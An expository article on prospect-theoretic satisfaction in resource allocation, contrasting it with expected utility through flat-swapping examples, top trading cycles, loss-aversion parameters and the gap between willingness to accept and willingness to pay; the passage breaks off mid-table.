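# Prospect-theoretic satisfaction in resource allocation and how it differs from expected utility

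## Allocation problems and the expected-utility account of preference

An allocation problem consists of deciding which agent gets which resource. Often the agents already hold something. For example, tenants live in flats, employees occupy posts, and students have rooms from last year. Economists usually judge a reassignment by what each agent ends up with. Prospect-theoretic satisfaction instead depends on what each agent gains or loses relative to what it held before, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The name comes from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The older account, expected utility, goes back to a 1738 essay by Daniel Bernoulli and is still the usual starting point in economics.

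Reassignment among people who already hold something is common. Social housing tenants in the United Kingdom swap homes through "mutual exchange" schemes, with their landlords' consent, and public employees in Turkey may trade posts between locations, a practice called becayiş. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets* (Salman, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) uses both as motivating cases and notes that neither involves side payments. A tenant who gives up a good flat therefore gets no cash in compensation.

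### Three tenants and three flats

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla live in flats A, B and C respectively. The flat each tenant starts with is that tenant's endowment. An assignment states who ends up in which flat, one flat each, so there are six possible assignments. The tenants rank the flats as follows, best first:

- Ana: B, C, A
- Ben: A, B, C
- Carla: A, B, C

These rankings are ordinal, meaning they record the order of the options but not the distances between them. In *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, Roth and Postlewaite (1977) gave their traders "purely ordinal preferences", and the basic theory of such markets needs nothing more. The numbers 3, 2, 1 can represent Carla's ranking of the flats, but so can 100, 2, 1 or any other numbers in the same order.

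An assignment is individually rational if no tenant ends up with a flat they like less than their endowment. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, treats this as a minimal condition for voluntary participation, since a tenant who expects to do worse can refuse to take part. An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment is better for at least one tenant and worse for none.

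| Ana gets | Ben gets | Carla gets | Individually rational | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | yes | no |
| B | A | C | yes | yes |
| C | B | A | yes | yes |
| C | A | B | yes | yes |
| B | C | A | no | yes |
| A | C | B | no | no |

Leaving everyone in place harms nobody, but it is inefficient because Ana and Ben would both rather swap. Giving B to Ana and A to Carla is efficient and puts both in their favourite flats, but it moves Ben from B to C, which he likes less.

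The participation condition matters in practice. Several American universities, including Duke and Harvard, have let students either keep last year's room or give it up and join a queue for the remaining rooms. Sönmez (2024) explains in *Minimalist Market Design* that a student who gives up a room may end up with a worse one, so many have little reason to do so, and exchanges that would have helped several people never happen.

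Top trading cycles (TTC) avoids this. David Gale invented the procedure, and Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974. Each tenant points to the owner of the flat they want most. Because the number of tenants is finite, following the pointing from any tenant eventually leads back to someone already reached, so there is always at least one cycle. A cycle may be a single person pointing to themselves. Everyone in a cycle takes the flat of the person they pointed to and leaves. The remaining tenants then point again among the remaining flats.

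In the example, Ana and Ben point to each other, and Carla points to Ana. Ana and Ben form a cycle, swap flats and leave. Carla is alone in the second round, points to herself and keeps C. The resulting allocation is the second row of the table.

Carla stays in her last choice, although the fourth row would have given all three tenants a flat they preferred to their own. Under the fourth row, however, Ana and Ben could withdraw their flats and swap them, which would give Ana B instead of C and still leave Ben with A. The fourth row is therefore outside the core, the set of assignments for which no group can reallocate its own endowments so that some member gains and none loses. Roth and Postlewaite proved that when the rankings contain no ties, the core contains exactly one assignment, the one TTC finds.

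Requiring a mechanism to be strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, also leads to TTC. Suppose an authority chose the fourth row, and Ana anticipated it. She could falsely report the ranking B, A, C. Both assignments that give her C would then fail individual rationality, leaving the swap with Ben as the only one that passes both tests, so she would get B. The same strategy works against the third row. More generally, Ma proved in 1994 that with strict rankings, TTC is the only rule that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. Ekici has since shown that this holds even if the efficiency test requires only that no two agents would want to swap what they have received.

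### Lotteries and the four axioms

An ordinal ranking cannot express whether flat B is, for Carla, nearly as good as A or barely better than C. Expected utility extracts that information from choices under risk. Its objects are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it requires an agent's preferences among lotteries to satisfy four axioms, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) review in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*:

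- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some probability mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: the agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if it weakly prefers αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N, for every third lottery N and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

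Independence is the contentious axiom. It requires that mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison not change which side is preferred. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for whom the theorem is named, did not list it in 1944. They had assumed it without noticing, as Paul Samuelson came to suspect and Edmond Malinvaud confirmed in 1952.

The theorem is that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it attached a number u(x) to every outcome x and picked the lottery with the highest expected utility:

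U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Carla's utilities can be derived from her preferences. Suppose she can have either B for certain or a draw that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. By continuity, she is indifferent at some p, say 0.7. Let u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0 and u(B) = p = 0.7. Now suppose a lottery gives her an even chance of B or C. Independence permits replacing B with the draw she considers equally good, which gives a 0.35 chance of A and a 0.65 chance of C. The lottery's expected utility is also ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35. Every lottery over the three flats can be reduced in this way to some chance of A against C, and a lottery with a larger chance of A is better.

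The numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means u can be replaced by βu + γ for any β above zero and any γ. With β = 100 and γ = 50, Carla's utilities become 150, 120 and 50, and B still lies seven tenths of the way from C to A. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which preserves her ranking of the flats but not of the lotteries. Under the original numbers she prefers B for sure to a 60 per cent chance of A (0.7 against 0.6), but under the squared ones she prefers the gamble. Differences in utility are therefore meaningful here, as they were not in the ordinal setting, but only within one agent's scale.

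Conversely, anyone who maximises the expectation of some utility function satisfies all four axioms, as Peterson shows in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has written the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

### What counts as an outcome

That construction works for any outcomes A, B and C. The outcomes could be flats, or they could include "living in B after moving up from C" and "living in B after moving down from A" as separate outcomes with different utilities. O'Donoghue and Sprenger state explicitly that the axioms constrain choices among lotteries but leave open how the outcomes are described.

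Economists nearly always take the outcomes to be final wealth or, outside money gambles, final consumption. This assumption is usually called integration, because the agent merges whatever the gamble brings with everything else it has. An agent with wealth w then values a money lottery at p₁u(w + x₁) + … + pₙu(w + xₙ). Integration lets economists use one utility function for insurance, investment and gambling, and allow for people becoming less averse to risk as they grow richer. But it is an addition to the axioms, and Kahneman and Tversky (1979) listed it separately from the expectation rule among the tenets they meant to attack in *Prospect Theory*.

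The standard model assumes both that utility depends only on final holdings and that the agent values risky outcomes by expected utility. It implies that living in C is worth the same to Ben whether he started in C or gave up B to get there.

Since there are two assumptions, there are two ways to leave the standard model, and they are easy to confuse. A model is reference-dependent if value depends on how an outcome compares with some reference point. A model is non-expected-utility if it abandons the expectation rule, for instance by replacing probabilities with something else. An agent can do the first without the second. Let r be its reference point and v a function defined on gains and losses, and let it rank lotteries by

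V(L | r) = p₁v(x₁ − r) + … + pₙv(xₙ − r)

As long as r stays fixed, v(x − r) is a function of x alone. By Peterson's direction of the theorem, this agent then satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, so an observer who saw it choose from only one starting position would see no violations. The agent departs from the standard model when r changes. Harry Markowitz had already proposed a theory of this type in 1952, which defined utility on gains and losses and kept the expectation rule.

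### Prospect theory and a reversal of choices

Prospect theory makes both departures. It assigns value to changes from a reference point, usually what the person currently has. Losses weigh more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) reports that most undergraduates in one sample refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. An additional unit of gain or loss also matters less the farther it is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The step from winning 100 to winning 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and the same is true of losses. The value function is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses.

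The second departure is that prospect theory multiplies the value of an outcome by a decision weight π(p), whereas expected utility multiplies the outcome's utility by its probability p. The weight tends to exceed p when p is very small and to fall below it otherwise. Kahneman and Tversky also supposed that people edit a problem before they evaluate it, and in particular tend to ignore whatever the options have in common.

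Two problems from the 1979 article bear directly on integration. Kahneman and Tversky gave each problem to a different group, asking respondents to imagine they had received a sum of money on top of whatever they owned, and then to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome.

| Received first | Gamble | Sure option | Respondents | Chose gamble | Chose sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | even chance to win 1,000 or nothing | win 500 | 70 | 16% | 84% |
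| 2,000 | even chance to lose 1,000 or nothing | lose 500 | 68 | 69% | 31% |

In both problems, the gamble leaves the respondent with 2,000 or 1,000 at even odds, and the sure option leaves them with 1,500. An agent who cares only about final holdings therefore has no reason to answer the two problems differently. But 84 per cent of respondents took the sure amount in the first problem, and only 31 per cent did in the second. If the two groups were alike, at least 53 per cent of such people (84 minus 31) would take the sure amount in the first problem and gamble in the second.

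Diminishing sensitivity accounts for both majorities. The sure 500 beats an even chance of 1,000 if a gain of 1,000 is worth less than twice a gain of 500, and an even chance of losing 1,000 beats a sure loss of 500 if the larger loss hurts less than twice as much as the smaller one. Loss aversion plays no part, because neither problem sets gains against losses. A decision weight below one half for an even chance would also push both choices in the observed directions, so this pair of problems cannot be used to separate the effect of the value curve from that of the weights. Either way, the choices are evidence against integration, because the two problems are equivalent under any rule that depends only on final amounts and their probabilities, weighted or not.

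The choices were hypothetical, though the sums were not trivial (the median Israeli family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month), and no individual in the published comparison answered both questions. In their 1984 article, Kahneman and Tversky reported a similar reversal with two programmes against a disease. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 22 per cent when they were described as deaths. They also found that such reversals persist even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes.

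The reversal in the money problems follows from the theory only if respondents treat the initial 1,000 or 2,000 as already theirs, so that it becomes part of the reference point. If they counted from their wealth before the bonus, both problems would offer the same gains, 1,500 for sure against 2,000 or 1,000, and a reference-dependent agent would choose the same way in both, as a standard agent would.

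## How gains and losses enter an agent's utility

The reversal in the bonus problems requires only that the value function be curved. Predicting a price or a trade also requires knowing how strongly it curves and how much steeper it is for losses. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky specified only the function's general shape. According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger, loss aversion was the part of the theory Kahneman and Tversky were least confident about. Most later work assumes a sharp corner at the reference point, which Kahneman and Tversky drew but did not list among the function's properties.

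### The value function in numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied a formula. For a gain or loss of x,

v(x) = xᵅ if x ≥ 0
v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵝ if x < 0

The exponents α and β set how strongly sensitivity diminishes for gains and for losses, and an exponent of 1 means it does not diminish. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman chose power functions because only with these does multiplying every outcome of a gamble by some number also multiply the equally good sure amount by that number. Their data came close to this pattern.

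The data came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A student compared a gamble with seven sure amounts, then with seven more spaced closely around the point where the student had switched between the gamble and the sure amount. The gamble's cash equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest refused. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25, though later estimates of λ vary.

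Switching the parameters on one at a time shows what each does:

| Change x | α = β = 1, λ = 1 | α = β = 1, λ = 2.25 | α = β = 0.88, λ = 1 | α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +200 | 200 | 200 | 105.9 | 105.9 |
| +100 | 100 | 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| −100 | −100 | −225 | −57.5 | −129.5 |
| −200 | −200 | −450 | −105.9 | −238.3 |

An exponent of 0.88 bends the curve only slightly. The first 100 of a gain adds 57.5 to its value and the second adds 48.4, so an even chance of 200 or nothing is worth the same as a certain gain of about 91, compared with its expected value of 100. The students' median answer was 76. Decision weights account for most of the difference. The fitted weight for an even chance of a gain is about 0.42, which lowers the prediction to 75.

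Loss aversion matters only when a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. Leaving decision weights aside, an agent with the parameters in the last column needs a possible gain of 251 to accept an even chance of losing 100. Without curvature it would need 225, and without loss aversion only 100. The students' median answer was 202, so the fitted parameters overestimate the gain required. These parameters are medians of values fitted to each student separately, and such medians need not reproduce the median answer to any one question.

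Another pair of problems distinguishes the corner at zero from ordinary curvature. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning an amount they set. Their median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more in winnings to make up for $30 more in losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to all the fixed outcomes, which turned every loss into a gain. An agent who cares about final holdings, and whose attitude to risk hardly changes with an extra $70, would answer $182. The students' median was $149, so an extra $29 on the better outcome was enough to make up for $30 less on the worse one.

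Since the curvature is slight, much applied work drops it and uses the two-part linear form, in which v(x) is x for a gain and λx for a loss. An agent with this function accepts an even chance of winning X or losing Y whenever X exceeds λY, at any stakes. Expected utility cannot reproduce this pattern. O'Donoghue and Sprenger cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that an expected-utility agent who refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, however large the prize. A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a range as short as $210, so an agent who refuses the small bet needs a curve that bends noticeably even there. If the agent refuses it at every wealth level, the curve must keep bending at that rate, until further gains are worth almost nothing. A two-part linear agent with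 λ = 2 refuses the small bet but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum above $2,000.

The parameter λ has a clear meaning in the power form only when α and β are equal. Otherwise a loss of x outweighs a gain of x by the factor λxᵝ⁻ᵅ, which depends on x. With α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and λ = 2.25, the factor is 2.25 for one unit of money and about 4.5 for a thousand, so counting in pence instead of pounds would change the factor. Peters (2010) notes in *A preference foundation for constant loss aversion* that researchers measure loss aversion in different ways. Some compare the value of losing one unit with that of gaining one, as Tversky and Kahneman did, and others compare the slopes of the curve on either side of the reference point. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* favours comparing slopes, because comparing whole gains with whole losses can mix loss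 aversion with curvature and probability weighting.

### Several goods at once

Gambles over money have a single dimension, but a choice can involve several dimensions and no risk. A tenant who changes flats, for example, may gain floor space but have less money left after rent. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended prospect theory to such choices, and Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, restate the extension formally. A standard consumer has one ranking of all bundles of goods, while a reference-dependent consumer has a separate ranking for each reference point. Each of these rankings is complete, transitive and favours more over less. The theory adds three conditions on how the ranking changes when the reference point moves.

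Suppose Ben is comparing a larger flat with a smaller, cheaper one. Suppose also that the floor area from which he measures gains and losses increases, while his reference amount of money stays the same.

- Loss aversion: if the smaller flat matched the old reference area and the larger one at least matches the new one, the change favours the larger flat. Taking the smaller flat used to be neutral in floor space and is now a loss.
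- Diminishing sensitivity in gains: if both flats are still at or above the new reference area, the change favours the larger flat or makes no difference. The gap between them now lies nearer the reference point and so counts for at least as much.
- Diminishing sensitivity in losses: if both flats were already at or below the old reference area, the change favours the smaller flat or makes no difference, since the gap now lies farther away.

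To see the effect on trade-offs, take the two-part linear form for each dimension. Ben's reference point is 60 square metres and £1,000 a month left after rent. Let a square metre gained be worth 10 and a square metre lost −20, and let a pound gained be worth 1 and a pound lost −2. The rate at which he exchanges space for money then depends on which side of the reference point he is on:

| Floor space | Money | Pounds a month that offset one square metre |
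|---|---|---|
| gain | gain | 10 |
| loss | loss | 10 |
| gain | loss | 5 |
| loss | gain | 20 |

Starting from his reference point, Ben would pay at most £5 a month for an extra square metre but would want at least £20 a month to give one up. An indifference curve joins combinations that an agent finds equally good. Ben's curve through the reference point has a corner there, because the exchange rate jumps from £5 to £20 per square metre. On a smooth curve, the two rates would be almost the same for a small enough change.

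Tversky and Kahneman use the term "constant loss aversion" for the case in which the multiplier λ is a fixed number. Peters distinguishes two ways in which λ is constant. It is the same for small and large losses, and it does not change when the reference point moves. It may still differ between goods, so an agent could be loss-averse about floor space but not about money.

When there is no risk, diminishing sensitivity to losses has much weaker support than loss aversion. It implies that an agent who must give things up would rather take the whole loss in one good. With the 1992 parameters, and units of two goods that matter equally, losing four units of one good lowers utility by 7.6, while losing two of each lowers it by 8.3. Indifference curves among losses should therefore bow outwards, away from the origin. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and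 Riskless Choice*, tested this with two real consumer goods, giving the same people choices with and without risk. Under risk, the participants were cautious about gains and sought risk in losses, as prospect theory predicts. Without risk, their indifference curves bowed inwards for losses just as they did for gains. Munro and Sugden had already observed that diminishing sensitivity to losses isn't needed to explain the known effects of reference points on consumer choice. A model of riskless choice can therefore drop this condition, keep the corner at the reference point, and lose little explanatory power.

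### Intrinsic utility plus gain-loss utility

Munro and Sugden describe an odd consequence of counting only changes, using a model that adds up a value for the change in each good. Suppose someone gladly trades some of one good for some of another at market prices. Once the new holdings become the reference point, the same trade offers the same gain and loss as before, so the person keeps repeating it until the first good runs out. To avoid this, utility has to depend on the amounts held as well as the changes.

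Koszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, therefore add the two together. Losing a mug is unpleasant, but its former owner also has no mug to use the next day. For a bundle x with reference point r, and goods numbered k = 1, 2, …,

U(x | r) = Σ mₖ(xₖ) + Σ μ(mₖ(xₖ) − mₖ(rₖ))

The first sum is intrinsic utility, one term for each good. The second is gain-loss utility. For each good, the agent compares the intrinsic utility of what it gets with that of the reference amount, and the function μ converts the difference into a sense of gain or loss. Koszegi and Rabin allow μ to curve, but most applications use the two-part linear version:

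μ(z) = ηz if z ≥ 0
μ(z) = ηλz if z < 0

Here η is the gain-loss weight. Koszegi and Rabin set r to what the agent expected to get, but the formula works equally well with r set to the endowment.

This form leaves the modeller much less freedom than the 1991 theory. O'Donoghue and Sprenger write out a looser version in which each good has its own η and λ, so three goods require six free parameters. Koszegi and Rabin's form has only two, η and λ, for any number of goods. The modeller must also choose intrinsic utilities, but any standard analysis requires that.

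Koszegi and Rabin defend the restriction with a thought experiment. Someone who owns 100 paper clips and 100 ten-dollar bills must accept one of two gambles, an even chance of gaining or losing one paper clip or the same gamble with one bill. Virtually all of the more than eighty students they asked chose to risk the paper clip. Intrinsic utility is nearly linear for such small stakes, so its expected change is close to zero in either gamble, and the choice depends on gain-loss utility. If gains and losses are measured in intrinsic utility, the paper clip gamble must be less unpleasant because a paper clip is worth so little. A model with separate parameters for each good can produce either answer.

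The restriction also fixes the proportions between the exchange rates. If a square metre has 10 times the intrinsic value of a pound, and η = 1 and λ = 2, Ben's four rates become 10, 10, 6.67 and 15. The first two must be equal, and the third must be below them by the same factor as the fourth is above them. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, point out that all earlier applications had imposed these proportions without testing them, and had also assumed that utility adds up across goods. When they relaxed both assumptions and applied the model to data on New York cab drivers' working hours, its predictive success rose considerably for some drivers.

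However, the model cannot be tested if all its assumptions are relaxed. Blow and Crawford prove that if a researcher can choose the reference points freely, the model fits any set of purchases. The researcher can place each reference point at the bundle the consumer bought and make the corner there sharp enough that no other affordable bundle looks better. Even when the reference points are known, the model rules out almost nothing unless sensitivity is constant. Constant sensitivity means that the ranking of bundles depends on which goods are in gain and which are in loss, but not on how far away the reference point is. The two-part linear form satisfies this condition.

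The standard model is a special case in two ways. If η = 0, the second sum disappears. If λ = 1, gains and losses have equal weight and the formula reduces to

U(x | r) = (1 + η)m(x) − ηm(r)

where m(x) is total intrinsic utility. The last term is the same for every option the agent might choose, so the agent ranks bundles and lotteries exactly as m does. The level of U still falls when the reference point rises, however. An agent without loss aversion can be less satisfied after a disappointment and yet make all the choices of a standard agent.

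Because intrinsic utility counts losses and gains equally, it dilutes loss aversion. Around the reference point, one unit of intrinsic utility gained adds 1 + η to the total and one unit lost subtracts 1 + ηλ. The ratio that an observer could detect in choices is

k = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

With η = 1 and λ = 2, k is 1.5. Koszegi and Rabin prove more generally that the observable ratio is always below λ. The 1992 formula has no separate intrinsic term, so its λ corresponds to k. Matching a ratio of 2.25 with η = 1 requires a λ of 3.5 in Koszegi and Rabin's form.

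Intrinsic utility can also hide loss aversion altogether. Koszegi and Rabin imagine someone who has one quart less water than they need to survive. Gaining a quart would save the person's life, while losing one would change little, so the gain can matter more than the loss even though λ is above 1.

The reference point can affect choices that involve no risk because μ is applied to each good separately. Suppose instead that each flat has a single intrinsic utility and the agent compares flats only as wholes. Take Carla's numbers, 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, with η = 1 and λ = 2, and suppose she lives in B. Moving to A is worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, staying is worth 0.7, and moving to C is worth 0 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.4. Her order is still A, B, C, and it would be the same from any starting flat. Peters's model also uses a single scale, so its ranking of outcomes that involve no risk never depends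 on the reference point.

Carla's choices under risk do change if she lives in B. She was indifferent between B for certain and a 70 per cent chance of A with C otherwise, but now she needs a 78 per cent chance of A, because A would be a gain and C a loss. If she lives in A or C, the figure is still 70 per cent, because the other two flats are both losses relative to A and both gains relative to C.

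### The prices of sellers, buyers and choosers

When one agent holds a good and another holds money, the good and the money are separate dimensions, and the reference point affects the price each agent will agree to. Let v now be a number, the good's intrinsic value in money, and let each pound have an intrinsic value of 1. O'Donoghue and Sprenger derive three prices, each from a different starting position.

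A seller has the good, and the reference point is to keep it and receive nothing. Keeping it gives v, with no gain or loss. Selling at price p gives intrinsic utility p, a gain in money worth ηp, and a loss of the good worth −ηλv. The seller therefore agrees if

p + ηp − ηλv ≥ v

which rearranges to p(1 + η) ≥ v(1 + ηλ). The lowest acceptable price, or willingness to accept, is

WTA = v(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

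A buyer starts without the good. Not buying gives 0. Buying gives intrinsic utility v − p, a gain of the good worth ηv, and a loss of money worth −ηλp. The buyer agrees if

v − p + ηv − ηλp ≥ 0

or p(1 + ηλ) ≤ v(1 + η). The highest price the buyer offers, or willingness to pay, is

WTP = v(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

A chooser also starts without the good but pays nothing, and chooses to receive either the good or an amount of money p. The good gives utility v + ηv and the money gives p + ηp. Both are gains, so the factor 1 + η cancels and the chooser is indifferent when p = v.

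If a mug has an intrinsic value v of £6, and η = 1 and λ = 2, the seller asks for at least £9 (1.5v), the chooser values it at £6 (v), and the buyer offers at most £4 (0.67v). In the standard model all three prices are £6, apart from a small effect from the seller starting one mug richer than the buyer. Comparing the seller with the chooser helps rule out this effect, because both face the same two final outcomes, a mug or some money, and differ only in their reference points.

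A fourth price comes from an owner who must give up either the good or some money. Losing the good lowers utility by v + ηλv and losing the money lowers it by p + ηλp, so this agent too is indifferent at p = v. The reference point moves the price away from v only when one side of the exchange is a gain and the other a loss. Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997), in *A Test of the Theory of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, identify eight ways in all of asking people to weigh money against a good, and the 1991 theory predicts systematic differences between them.

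In terms of the ratio k, WTA is kv and WTP is v/k, so WTA/WTP is k². The seller's reluctance to lose the good and the buyer's reluctance to lose money each contribute one factor of k. In the mug example, WTA/WTP is 2.25 although λ is 2, and it matches the 1992 estimate of λ only by coincidence.

| η | λ | k | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
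| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

For a given λ above 1, the ratio can lie anywhere between 1 and λ², depending on η. Prices alone are therefore not enough to determine λ, because the three middle rows all have k = 1.5 and give the same predictions for sellers, buyers and choosers.

The model makes a prediction that can be tested without knowing η or λ. Because the same μ applies to goods and money, WTA divided by the chooser's value must equal the chooser's value divided by WTP, since both ratios equal k. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that early experiments usually found the first ratio larger, with choosers valuing the good only slightly above what buyers would pay. Many took this to mean that people are less loss-averse about money than about goods, or not loss-averse about money at all. If spending money does not count as a loss, the buyer's condition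 becomes v − p + ηv − ηp ≥ 0, WTP rises to v, and the whole gap between WTA and WTP comes from the seller. The looser version with a separate λ for each good allows this, but Koszegi and Rabin's form does not.

*Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) reports an adversarial collaboration, a joint experiment by researchers who disagreed about whether people who give up money for goods regard the outlay as a loss or as a forgone gain. The results did not settle the dispute, but Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues judged them broadly consistent with outlays being losses, as the WTP formula assumes. If outlays are losses, the small gap between choosers and buyers in the early experiments needs another explanation.

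## Why loss-averse agents trade less and the starting assignment persists

A seller's lowest price is kv and a buyer's highest is v/k, where k = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). Suppose a parking space has an intrinsic value of £100 to Ana and £130 to Ben. If η = 1 and λ = 2 for both, k is 1.5.

| Who starts with the space | Owner's lowest price | Other person's highest price | Outcome | Outcome in the standard model |
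|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £150 | £86.67 | Ana keeps it | Ben buys it for £100 to £130 |
| Ben | £195 | £66.67 | Ben keeps it | Ben keeps it |

A sale requires the buyer's v/k to be at least the seller's kv, so the buyer must value the space at least k² times as much as the seller does. Here k² is 2.25 and Ana values the space at £100, so Ben would have to value it at £225 or more to buy it from her. Whoever starts with the space therefore keeps it unless the other person values it at least 2.25 times as much.

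If Ben does not feel the money he pays as a loss, he will offer up to his full £130, and the threshold falls to k, or 1.5. He still cannot buy the space, but someone who valued it at £160 could.

In ordinary shopping the threshold may be lower still. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, argue that shopkeepers do not feel selling stock as a loss, and that customers do not feel normal spending as a loss unless the price seems unusually high. If both points hold, the threshold is 1, as in the standard model. They expect loss aversion to affect mainly the owners of things bought for use, which would include flats and parking spaces.

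### The Coase theorem

According to the Coase theorem, which is based on Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost, parties who have clear property rights and can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome. The theorem's independence claim is that the same party ends up with the resource whoever held it at the start, so the starting assignment affects only who pays whom.

In the standard model, Ben gets the parking space regardless of who starts with it. With loss aversion, whoever starts with the space keeps it, even though Ana and Ben know each other's values and can bargain for free. If a landlord handed out spaces at random and expected tenants to trade until the spaces reached the people who value them most, many tenants would simply keep the spaces they were assigned.

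Economists have long recognised one exception to the independence claim, the income effect. Owning the space makes Ana slightly richer, and richer people may pay more for parking. But this effect is tiny for small items. If Ana has £50,000 and her value for the space rises in proportion to her wealth, an extra £100 raises that value from £100 to £100.20. The starting position could then change who ends up with the space only if Ben's value were within pennies of hers. The effect also shrinks as wealth grows, whereas the gap between kv and v/k is a fixed proportion of the item's value. The formulas for WTA and WTP contain no income effect because they treat the intrinsic utility of money as linear.

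Kahneman and colleagues relate the problem to the introductory economics rule that two indifference curves never cross. The rule assumes that exchanges are reversible, so someone who is only just willing to swap x for y should, once they hold y, be only just willing to swap back. Ana is only just willing to sell her space at £150, but after selling she would pay no more than £66.67 to get it back.

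### How much trade a market loses

Suppose an experimenter gives mugs to a randomly chosen half of a group and then opens a market. The standard model predicts that half the mugs will be sold. Kahneman and colleagues explain that the mugs should end up with the half of the group who value them most, and on average half of those people already have one.

To find the loss-averse prediction, let values be spread evenly between £0 and £10 among both owners and non-owners. At a price p, the owners with kv ≤ p sell, which is a fraction p/(10k) of them. The non-owners with v/k ≥ p buy, which is a fraction 1 − kp/10. Supply equals demand at

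p = 10k/(1 + k²)

and the fraction of owners who sell is 1/(1 + k²). Since the standard fraction is one half, trade as a share of the standard prediction is

2/(1 + k²)

With k = 1.5 and loss aversion on both sides, the share is 62 per cent and the price falls from £5 to £4.62. If buyers do not feel their outlay as a loss, so that only sellers are loss-averse, the share is 2/(1 + k), or 80 per cent, and the price rises from £5 to £6.

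Trade holds up fairly well in this example because values go all the way down to zero, so many non-owners value a mug at several times what some owners do. The effect is much larger when people's values are similar. For values spread evenly between a and b, the share of standard trade is

2(b − ak²)/((1 + k²)(b − a))

and there is no trade at all once b is at most ak². The table keeps the average value at £5 and k at 1.5.

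| Range of values | Owners who sell, standard model | Owners who sell, k = 1.5 | Share of standard trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 to £10 | 50% | 31% | 62% |
| £1 to £9 | 50% | 26% | 52% |
| £2 to £8 | 50% | 18% | 36% |
| £3 to £7 | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| £3.50 to £6.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The amount of trade depends on the proportional spread of people's values, since doubling everyone's value would change nothing. Trade approaches the standard level only when values differ by large multiples. If the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, trade as a share of the standard level is 2Φ(−ln k/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 1.5, that is 69 per cent for σ = 1 and 84 per cent for σ = 2. An observer therefore cannot infer k from low trade without knowing how much people's values differ.

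### When the reference point follows the trade

These calculations cover a single round of trade. Munro and Sugden point out that people seem to adopt a new holding as their reference point within minutes. They model trade as a sequence in which each exchange resets the reference point for the next, and they assume that traders do not foresee this shift.

The final assignment can depend on past events that no longer affect anyone's values. Suppose Ana starts with the parking space and Ben takes a job that requires a car, which raises the space's value to him to £240. He can now offer £160, and Ana sells. Later he leaves the job, and his value falls to £80. In the standard model Ana would buy the space back, since she still values it at £100. With loss aversion, Ben wants £120 for it and Ana will pay only £66.67, so he keeps it.

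The size of the steps can matter too. Munro and Sugden give a family of preferences with no corner at the reference point. In one example, a person with reference amounts r₁ and r₂ of two goods prefers the bundle with the smaller value of r₁^1.5/x₁ + r₂^1.5/x₂. A person who holds 4 units of each will not exchange them for 9 units of one good and 1.2 of the other, because the sum would rise from 4 to 7.6. Yet if the reference point updates after each exchange, the person will accept any series of small enough steps that each increase √x₁ + √x₂. That quantity is 4 at the start and 4.1 at the refused bundle, so the person can reach that bundle in small steps. Smaller steps do not help under the two-part linear form, because each one must still gain at least k times the intrinsic utility it gives up.

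A moving reference point could also lead someone round in a circle. Munro and Sugden construct an example with two goods, in which the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the changes:

| Exchange | Value of change in good 1 | Value of change in good 2 | Total |
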